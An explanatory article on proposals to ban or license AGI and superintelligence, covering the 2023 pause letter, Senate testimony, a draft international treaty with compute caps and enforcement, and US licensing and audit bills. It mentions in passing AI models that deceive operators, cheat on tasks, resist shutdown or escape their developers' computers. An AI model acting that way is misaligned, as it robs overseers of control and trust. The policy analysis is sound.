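# Banning or licensing the development of AGI and superintelligence

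## What a ban and a licence are, and how both came to be proposed for AGI

Banning and licensing are the two main legal ways that researchers, lawmakers and AI companies have proposed to restrain artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. A ban makes it illegal for anyone to build such a system, while a licensing law allows it only with approval from a public authority, which sets requirements and checks whether the developer meets them. Both ideas reached mainstream politics within about two months of each other in spring 2023, and some of the same people have backed both. As of early December 2026, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has adopted neither.

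### The terms

AGI means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Like a capable new colleague, an AGI could keep the accounts, draft a contract and learn an unfamiliar job within a few weeks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. It would have the kind of lead over people in law, physics, persuasion and military planning that a pocket calculator already has in long division.

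Definitions of AGI and superintelligence vary, and a statute needs a single one for each term it uses. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), defines AGI as systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the best humans. Later in 2025, Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and their co-authors set a lower threshold, the abilities of a well-educated adult. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% against that threshold, according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 counts any AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields as superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Under that wording,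 a system that only just meets Aguirre's definition of AGI could be illegal superintelligence.

A prohibition forbids an activity to everyone and offers no procedure for getting permission, as with printing banknotes at home. A moratorium, or pause, is a prohibition that ends on a set date or when a stated condition holds. For example, water companies ban hosepipes in a drought and lift the ban once the reservoirs refill. Conditional licensing forbids an activity unless an authority has approved the applicant or the system. Driving, for example, is illegal until a person passes the test, and becomes illegal again if they lose their licence.

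A licensing law, and often a ban too, also needs a way to tell which AI projects it covers. The usual candidate is a compute threshold, set as a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test that until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate the compute in advance. The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, which would take a laptop doing a trillion operations a second more than 300,000 years.

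### From a permanent ban to case-by-case approval

The possible regimes differ in what the law forbids by default, what would lift the restriction, and who, if anyone, can grant permission.

| Regime | Forbidden by default | Who can grant permission | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent prohibition | Building the system | Nobody | Only repeal of the law |
| Moratorium with lifting conditions | Building the system | Nobody | The stated conditions, for everyone at once |
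| Moratorium with an end date | Building the system | Nobody | The calendar |
| Conditional licensing | Building the system without approval | A licensing authority | Approval, one developer or one system at a time |

When a moratorium ends, all developers can proceed, including careless ones. A licensing law can stay in force permanently because each licence allows only the applicant who receives it to proceed.

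The labels "ban" and "licence" are a poor guide to strictness, though. An agency that demanded a mathematical proof of safety would probably license nobody, effectively banning development. A moratorium with an easy condition for lifting it might be over in a year.

Some proposals combine answers from more than one row. Aguirre would put a hard cap on the computing power anyone may use to train or run a model. Below the cap, developers of the riskiest systems would have to give safety guarantees before they built anything. The Sanders and Casar bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause and a system of government authorization, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

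### The pause letter and the request for licences

The call for a moratorium came first. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. The institute is a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology; Aguirre is its executive director and Tegmark its president. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

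The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to use the six months to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, a certification system and liability for harm. Together, these proposals contained most of the parts of a licensing regime except the licence itself. Within seven months the institute, which was behind the best-known calls for a halt, was also campaigning for licences. In October 2023 it and the youth group Encode Justice published another open letter, titled "AI Licensing for a Better Future".

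The pause letter applied to models "more powerful than GPT-4" but gave no method for deciding whether a half-trained model met that description. Compute was the obvious proxy, and the letter endorsed OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced projects agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows, but it did not specify how much compute a lab could use before it had to stop.

Two months later, in May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which made GPT-4, asked a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee for a licensing agency. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records the hearing. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear reactor without a licence from a commission, and asked whether Altman's tools should need a licence too. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specifics,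 Altman asked for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also asked for audits by outside experts and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet.

The other witnesses proposed different approaches. Gary Marcus, a professor and AI researcher, preferred one like the Food and Drug Administration's, which requires a company to make the case that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

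Graham's and Marcus's comparisons put the check at different stages, though nobody at the hearing dwelt on this. A reactor needs a licence before construction, whereas Marcus asked for a safety review before "widespread deployment", which would let a lab train whatever it liked and seek approval only when it wanted customers. A check at release is probably enough for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it comes too late if the fear is a system that slips out of its developer's control. Altman's answer fell between the two, since his licence would cover the development effort and his tests would come before deployment. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need such a scheme, which he wanted as systems approached AGI.

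Less than a week after the hearing, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international version of the idea. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) says that the most advanced projects would probably need "something like an IAEA", a reference to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The new authority would cover every project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then put it into law. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. *Governance of superintelligence* also suggests another option, a limit on how much frontier capability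 may grow each year, which doesn't fit well into any row of the table.

They also considered stopping, but argued against it. They wrote that because the benefits of superintelligence are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year and more and more groups are trying, a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. Their own proposal shares some of this difficulty, because an international inspectorate would also have to track computing power and electricity use across the world and find developers who hide.

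Altman later changed his public position. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, with Republicans now in control, he called prior government approval of models "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Fortune (2025) quoted him asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's next big appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, appeared on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Apart from a short preface, it is one sentence long. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no fixed end date, to remain in force until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports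 building it. It does not name anyone to judge when either condition is met. The 2023 letter was about the next generation of models, while the statement covers those only if they amount to superintelligence.

The institute defines superintelligence differently in its preface and its press release. The preface describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only "most" cognitive tasks. A machine that outperformed everyone at two-thirds of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would therefore meet only the press release's definition.

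The signatories drew more attention than the wording. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field, signed alongside Wozniak and Richard Branson. So did Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The total is uncertain. The statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the group Ekō, while another of the institute's pages gives 134,015.

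The institute released a US poll along with the statement. According to Hardin, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which would overstate the opposition because the remaining 95% would include anyone without an opinion.

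Russell, who signed the proposal, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the terms used above it is a moratorium, since no agency could approve an individual developer. But Russell has a point, because a licensing authority would also ask for evidence of safety. The difference is that the proposal requires convincing scientists and the public at large, rather than an agency reviewing a developer's application.

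Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks the safety condition defeats the ban, because no one can prove that a superintelligence is safe without first building one. As Marketing AI Institute summarises his argument, the prohibition would therefore require an officially sanctioned institution to build it. Governments, which already control armies and police, would presumably run that institution. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". If he is right, the statement's ban would in effect license a single developer. Bengio's comment at the launch suggests that scientists should first find out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people. The two sides disagree over whether scientists can learn this from weaker systems, and neither has yet shown that it is right.

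By late 2026, supporters of a ban in Congress include Sanders, Casar and Representative Yassamin Ansari. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) also calls for a ban, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty to impose one. OpenAI has moved back towards mandatory oversight. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) backed binding national rules for the leading labs. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not say how this would be enforced. The Trump administration wants neither a ban nor licensing, and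 The Standard reports that its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

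## How a prohibition on superintelligence would work

A law against building superintelligence would be very hard to apply, because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence. By the time tests revealed it, the law would already have been broken, possibly with irreversible consequences. A workable ban therefore has to forbid something earlier that inspectors can measure. Similarly, drink-driving laws exist to prevent crashes, but police can't measure how likely a driver is to crash, so the law limits blood alcohol instead, even though this penalises some drivers who would have got home safely.

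*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a complete draft treaty of this kind. The treaty would limit training compute and the chips that supply it, though Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI abilities directly. The draft, which they presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, has no official standing. They describe its numbers as best guesses and accept that the political will to adopt the treaty doesn't exist yet.

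### The duty and the limits

Under Article I, each country that joins promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", and to stop everyone within its borders from doing so. Because nobody knows where the danger begins, it also promises not to allow activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues added this second promise to cover superintelligence built by accident. They contrast it with the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans their use and transfer but doesn't cover testing such a laser or making one by mistake.

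The draft defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No prosecutor could prove that a half-trained model meets this definition. The draft therefore requires the treaty's members to presume that any developer who trains a model beyond the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Some drug laws similarly presume that anyone carrying more than a set amount of a drug intends to sell it.

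The limits themselves are in Articles II and IV.

| Operations used in training | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Nothing |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | A report in advance, approval from inspectors and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Forbidden, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception |
| More than 10^23, when retraining an existing model | Forbidden |

The main limit of 10^24 operations is lower than what developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. People could keep using these models. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of many of them, and nobody can recall the copies. The separate limit of 10^23 is meant to stop people from turning these older models into much stronger ones. Scher and colleagues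 point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

The draft sets the limit this low partly because training methods keep improving. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^24 in two years. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, and it also allows the limits to be changed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it.

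### Permission below the limit

A company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would first send the technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the facility and check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Both would have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model, and could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

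This is effectively a licence, though it isn't called one. It is in some respects stricter than the licensing agency Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, because it covers models far weaker than the leading ones and requires two rival governments to agree on each model.

The technical body could also make exceptions above the limit for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its head considers safe, as long as neither the United States nor China vetoed them. The draft therefore forbids superintelligence without exception, but makes permission possible, though hard to get, for a wide range of other systems. Unlike an ordinary licensing law, it gives a company no way to apply to build a general-purpose model approaching superintelligence, even if the company's last ten models behaved perfectly.

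### Control of the chips

The draft also puts hardware under supervision, because companies could easily ignore limits on training if they could train in secret. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a facility that inspectors know about and can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them under supervision. The owners of a large data centre could keep the building and the chips, but the owners of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

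Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because of how long training takes on a cluster of that size. It would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where the monitored band begins, and two years to perform 10^24, where the forbidden band begins. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours.

New chips would be supervised from the factory onwards, and a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could generally buy chips from one another, but the whole Executive Council would have to agree to any sale of chip-making machines, because otherwise a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

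Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would mainly have to distinguish running an old model, which would be legal, from training a new one. The versions of ChatGPT that existed when the treaty began could stay online, for example. If inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

### Countries that stay out

A single determined outsider could defeat a prohibition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

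The draft therefore gives members duties concerning countries that haven't signed. Members must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop the development of superintelligence there. They normally must not sell these countries AI chips or the machines that make them, although outsiders could still rent supervised chips in member states. The draft encourages but doesn't require members to help look for dangerous projects abroad.

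If a country went ahead anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII authorizes what the draft calls Protective Actions, including sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The same article applies to members that cheat. These actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the country taking them would have to explain them publicly and stop once the threat ended.

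Scher and colleagues justify using force to enforce a ban as self-defence, and argue that threatening it explicitly would deter people from breaking the ban. This goes well beyond the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members promise not to help others get nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty and built their own. Scher and colleagues think the world could not risk even one such exception with superintelligence.

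Article XII also has members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets its conditions, but a country outside the treaty has made no such promise. If that country had nuclear weapons, an airstrike on its data centres could start a nuclear war. Whether threatening a strike is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to be fatal, and the countries that refused to sign would presumably be the ones that thought this unlikely.

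### Aguirre's caps and strict liability

Aguirre would set the limit on training a thousand times higher, at 10^27 operations, and would also limit running a model to 10^20 operations per second. He proposes both caps in *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human that contains his detailed plan. No AI system had reached the training cap when he wrote, in early 2025. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would take nearly four months to perform that many operations.

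The cap on running a model exists because speed is itself dangerous. A model of modest size could still outpace any human institution if it ran on enough hardware. About 100,000 H100s can deliver 10^20 operations a second. Scher and colleagues set no fixed cap on running models. They hope to stop AI development before any model is dangerous merely to run, because policing what models do is harder than policing training.

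Aguirre's method of counting compute also covers distillation, a common technique in which developers train a small model on a large one's answers. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total. Otherwise, a company could use most of the compute to train the large model, then sell the small one with only its own training counted.

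He doesn't expect the caps to stop AGI, because a system could probably match human experts while staying below the caps. For AGI he relies first on strict liability. Anyone who builds or runs a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for the harm it causes, even after taking every reasonable precaution. The law already treats the owners of wild animals this way. All the companies involved would share the liability and have to settle among themselves who owes what. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

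A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or unable to do much without human direction, or that its risks are negligible. Self-driving cars would probably count as narrow and remain under the rules that already cover them. A system that uses less than a tenth of the compute caps would also be exempt. Aguirre hopes companies would choose to build these safer kinds of AI because their own leaders would bear the risk of building other kinds.

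Legislators could clarify liability quickly because they wouldn't first have to write detailed safety standards. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it expects that someone would survive to sue. Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right tool for preventing large-scale disasters, and he wants licensing to take over once governments can set it up.

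Aguirre's plan would ban only superintelligence and license AGI, although he presents it as closing the gates to both. Under his licensing tiers, the developer of a full AGI below the compute caps would need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan before training. Before release, the developer would also have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed below an authorized level, and build in an off switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre hopes nobody will meet these terms until AGI is controllable. Above the caps, no authority could approve a system until countries agreed to raise the caps.

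### Forbidding named abilities

Compute limits miss any dangerous system that needs little compute. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, tries to cover this gap by also forbidding particular abilities. Its 2024 plan, A Narrow Path, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. The plan would outlaw AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of the computers where their developers keep them, and systems whose abilities their developers can't bound in advance. It would also limit how generally intelligent a system may become.

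ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign to get such rules into national law, names automated AI research and hacking as abilities to prohibit. It would require companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use prohibited abilities. It also proposes a licensing system.

A rule based on named abilities targets the danger more directly than one based on a count of operations, but the abilities are much harder to define. Scher and colleagues mention that some large technology companies say AI already writes a substantial share of their code. If some of that code trains the next model, AI is improving AI. A strict reading of ControlAI's rule would outlaw this routine practice, while a loose one might permit the runaway self-improvement the rule is meant to prevent.

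Requiring proof before a system runs is also awkward, because ordinary tests involve running the system. A company would need other evidence, perhaps a design that physically prevents the model from reaching a network. Compute has none of these difficulties, which is probably why the other two designs rely mostly on it.

Aguirre says he would also endorse A Narrow Path, which he describes as a plan to channel all of the most advanced development through a single international body. He expects it to need even more political will than his own plan.

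### Is the limit too low?

The main argument for a ban is that no current test could justify a permit. Before approving a superintelligence, a licensing authority would have to know that it would stay under control once it surpassed its examiners. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can know this. Developers can't read a model's goals from its weights, and today's models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Regulators don't know how to fix this either. A careful authority would therefore reject every application, and a ban written into law would have the same result while sparing the authority years of lobbying.

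Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once a research field has spent years successfully solving such problems, there is a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They would also want a globally monitored project to build any superintelligence.

An obvious objection to a limit of 10^24 operations is that it forbids a lot of harmless work. The 50 to 100 models already above it in mid-2025 were not superintelligent, and Scher and colleagues themselves write that existing systems didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Models like these have also been tested in a sense, because millions of people have used them. The argument that nobody can test a superintelligence supports banning superintelligence, but it doesn't establish where the limit should be.

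Scher and colleagues reply that setting the limit too high is a far worse mistake than setting it too low, because everyone might die, whereas too low a limit would only deprive the world of some useful products. They also want a margin for better training methods. But their draft restricts research into those methods, and if that restriction worked, the margin could be smaller. If it failed completely and training methods kept improving by a factor of three a year, then in a little over six years a model trained at their limit would match one trained at Aguirre's limit today. A low limit therefore makes most sense as protection against research that continues despite the restriction. It offers less protection against a sudden discovery. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by about a factor of seven on its own, and a wholly different approach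 to AI might need far less.

The exceptions would allow some of the harmless work to continue. To approve a large medical model, the technical body would only have to determine that it is good at medicine and little else, which is much easier than determining whether a general-purpose system will obey people. Aguirre's exemptions rely on the same distinction between narrow and general-purpose systems.

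A ban based on a worse proxy for dangerous AI development would block more harmless activity and prevent less of the danger. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, reject a ban on new American data centres for roughly this reason, although both want superintelligence banned. People could still build dangerous AI under such a ban, which would presumably also block data centres that only run existing services.

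The treaty would mostly sacrifice the next general-purpose model, such as a somewhat better tutor or coding assistant. The case for banning such models depends on how smoothly abilities grow. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, an authority could test them one at a time and stop when the results became alarming, and banning them all would waste a lot of useful work. If abilities can jump between one model and the next, the authority might discover that a model is dangerous only after approving it. Scher and colleagues expect that a major innovation could arrive with little warning, and they would rather stop too early.

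## How a licensing regime for advanced AI would work

If AI abilities grow smoothly enough for a regulator to judge models one at a time, the hard choices are when to examine a model and what evidence to accept. American proposals differ widely on both. The two main Senate bills would let a developer release a model without prior approval.

### One model from application to revocation

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would take about five weeks to do this at full speed, and probably around three months in practice. No single proposal sets out every step the company would face, but together the proposals cover nearly all of them.

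A company would need a licence for any training run whose planned compute exceeded a threshold, and would apply before training starts. The two Senate bills, S. 5616 and S. 2938, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, while ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* suggests 10^25. ControlAI would require a detailed plan for managing the model's risks, including a way to shut it down. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an authority could also check the company's defences against theft and require it to assess the risks of the training run.

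At this stage the authority has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can inspect the company's security and study how its earlier models behaved. If satisfied, the authority would permit the training run, perhaps on condition that the company stops if early tests show something unexpected.

After training, the authority needs to know which dangerous abilities the model has and how well people can control it. Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts, as well as the company's own staff, to examine the model. To measure dangerous abilities under S. 5616, the government would first estimate how capable a person is of creating, say, a biological threat without a frontier model. Testers would then measure how much the new model adds to that capability.

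The authority could also grant a licence with limits. A framework that four senators proposed in April 2024 (Senator Reed's office, 2024) would have created several tiers of licence. A developer could release a low-risk model for anyone to download, but might be allowed to offer a riskier one only to vetted customers. If the company's model were unusually helpful to virologists, for example, the authority might license it only for approved laboratories.

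Supervision would continue after release, because users find new ways to use a model and developers connect it to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues propose repeating the risk assessment whenever significant new information emerges. A fixed-term licence would suit AI poorly, since retraining can change a model quickly. ControlAI would instead tie renewal to changes in the model. An application that closely resembled an existing one would get automatic approval, but a significant increase in the model's abilities would prompt a new review.

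Finally, the authority could revoke the licence, as European supervisors can revoke a bank's. The company could switch off a model running on its own servers that day, but revocation would achieve little if it had published the weights, because other people would already have copies. Permission to publish weights is therefore effectively permanent, which is a good reason to reserve it for low-risk models, as in the senators' framework.

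### What each kind of licence can still prevent

A licence can apply to the developer, the training run or the release of the finished model. A developer's licence resembles an airline's operating certificate. It can keep out a company with poor security or a history of hiding accidents, but a company that qualifies could still build a dangerous model.

Only a licence for the training run can prevent a dangerous system from existing, but an authority has to decide on that licence with the least evidence. Anderljung and colleagues admit that approval at the development stage is less common than approval for sale, but they give two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who possess certain highly dangerous germs and toxins have to register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections.

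A deployment licence works more like drug approval. The authority can examine the finished model, so it has much better evidence, and it can protect the public from a model that would help criminals. But, like the release review that Marcus suggested to the Senate, a deployment licence comes too late if the model has already escaped or been stolen. It also doesn't cover what the developer does with the model in private. A company could use a new model to design its successor without ever selling the new model. Both Senate bills define deployment as giving people access to a model outside the developer's custody, so their restrictions on deployment wouldn't apply to this company.

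The licence to train is the most important of the three for superintelligence, because the worst outcomes could happen before any customer sees the model. ControlAI proposes training licences and separate licences for applications that use an approved model. Its plan would also require licences for data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 operations a second, equivalent to about 100 H100s, to make it hard to train in secret. ControlAI proposes these licences alongside a ban on superintelligence, and the Sanders and Casar bill also combines a ban with a permit system.

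### How the Senate bills dropped prior approval

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a licence for wide deployment and possibly another for development. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI, and that requiring it for the models of the time could burden developers more than the danger warranted.

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for licensing companies that develop models as sophisticated as GPT-4 or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. An independent body would make licences conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, data controls and the reporting of harmful incidents, and it could audit applicants. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice supported a similar system with several tiers, in which the developer would carry the burden of proof.

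The framework that Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed in April 2024 was narrower but still a licensing scheme. Developers would notify the government before training and obtain a licence before release. That December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned it into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, describes the change.

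The bill no longer required a licence. Instead, a developer would have to test its model, notify a new office in the Commerce Department and send in the results. The office could then begin a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. If it found serious risks that the developer hadn't dealt with, it could prohibit deployment. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could request another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

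But S. 5616 does not expressly require the developer to wait for the government's decision. The developer could publish the weights the day after sending its notice, and a prohibition three months later would come after thousands of people had downloaded them. The Secretary could perhaps prevent this, because the bill lets him set timelines by regulation.

The bill also lets the office test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had objected to a similar limit in the April framework, arguing in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that a highly autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. The senators added radiological threats to the list but not loss of control, so a model that resisted being switched off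 would pass the test if it gave no help with weapons or hacking.

Hawley and Blumenthal's next U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), does cover loss of control. The dangers it lists include systems that deceive their operators or undermine attempts to shut them down. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. Anyone who refused, or deployed a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

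Despite these demands, the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to block a release. A developer that cooperated fully could lawfully release a model that behaved deceptively in every test. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. It would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, among them nationalization. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

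Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls this a "de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that it would turn into active regulation. That seems plausible, since an official who had seen alarming test results would be under pressure to act. But under the law, that official could do little except warn people. Congress has also shown little urgency. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors and no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee in September 2025.

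The fine may be a weaker deterrent than it sounds. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade. That averages about $140 million a day, so the minimum fine would add less than 1% to this spending. A court could impose a larger fine because the bill sets no maximum.

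### Audits and emergency stops

An audit law requires a developer to explain what it is doing and let someone check, but the developer doesn't need permission to proceed. Similarly, a business can open without a financial auditor's approval, though the auditor can later report that it keeps poor records.

Illinois has passed SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's laws. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

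The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, would license the auditors of AI developers rather than the developers themselves. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a government-licensed organization to check whether their safety plans are adequate and whether they follow them. The government could revoke an auditor's licence for using obsolete methods or losing its independence. The developer would have to publish a risk report on each new model, but could wait until the model's release to do so.

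Other proposals also include a power to stop a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the same two representatives, would let the government halt dangerous deployments. Stan's (2026) *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a similar power.

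Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has shown to members of Congress, would make it much harder to block a model. The government could do so only to avert a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would cost over $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, or models that escape their developers' control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

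The table shows where these designs differ.

| Proposal | Must the developer wait for approval? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley framework, 2023 | Yes | Yes, by withholding a licence |
| Four senators' framework, April 2024 | Yes | Yes, by withholding a licence |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | No, unless regulations add a waiting period | Yes, after a review |
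| S. 2938, September 2025 | No, but it must join the testing programme | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No | Only through a court, if the developer breaks the rules |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | No | Only through a court, if disaster is imminent |

A government can stop a model quickly and effectively without an AI licensing law. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks. Licensing, however, puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. The model stays off the market until the developer has enough evidence in its favour, rather than staying on sale until the government has enough evidence to stop it. Such uncertainty would probably be normal with a system approaching superintelligence.

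Common Dreams makes a related argument for prior approval. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds fail against an existential catastrophe, much as Aguirre's strict liability does, because nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. Audits don't solve this problem unless someone acts on them in time. They could, however, give a future licensing authority much of the evidence it would need.

### How a licence becomes almost a ban

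Anyone who wants to build a nuclear power station in the United States has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it will be safe, and the commission can reject an application without showing that the plant would be dangerous. In January 2022 it rejected an application from the start-up Oklo because the company hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. The commission hadn't found the reactor unsafe, and Oklo was free to apply again.

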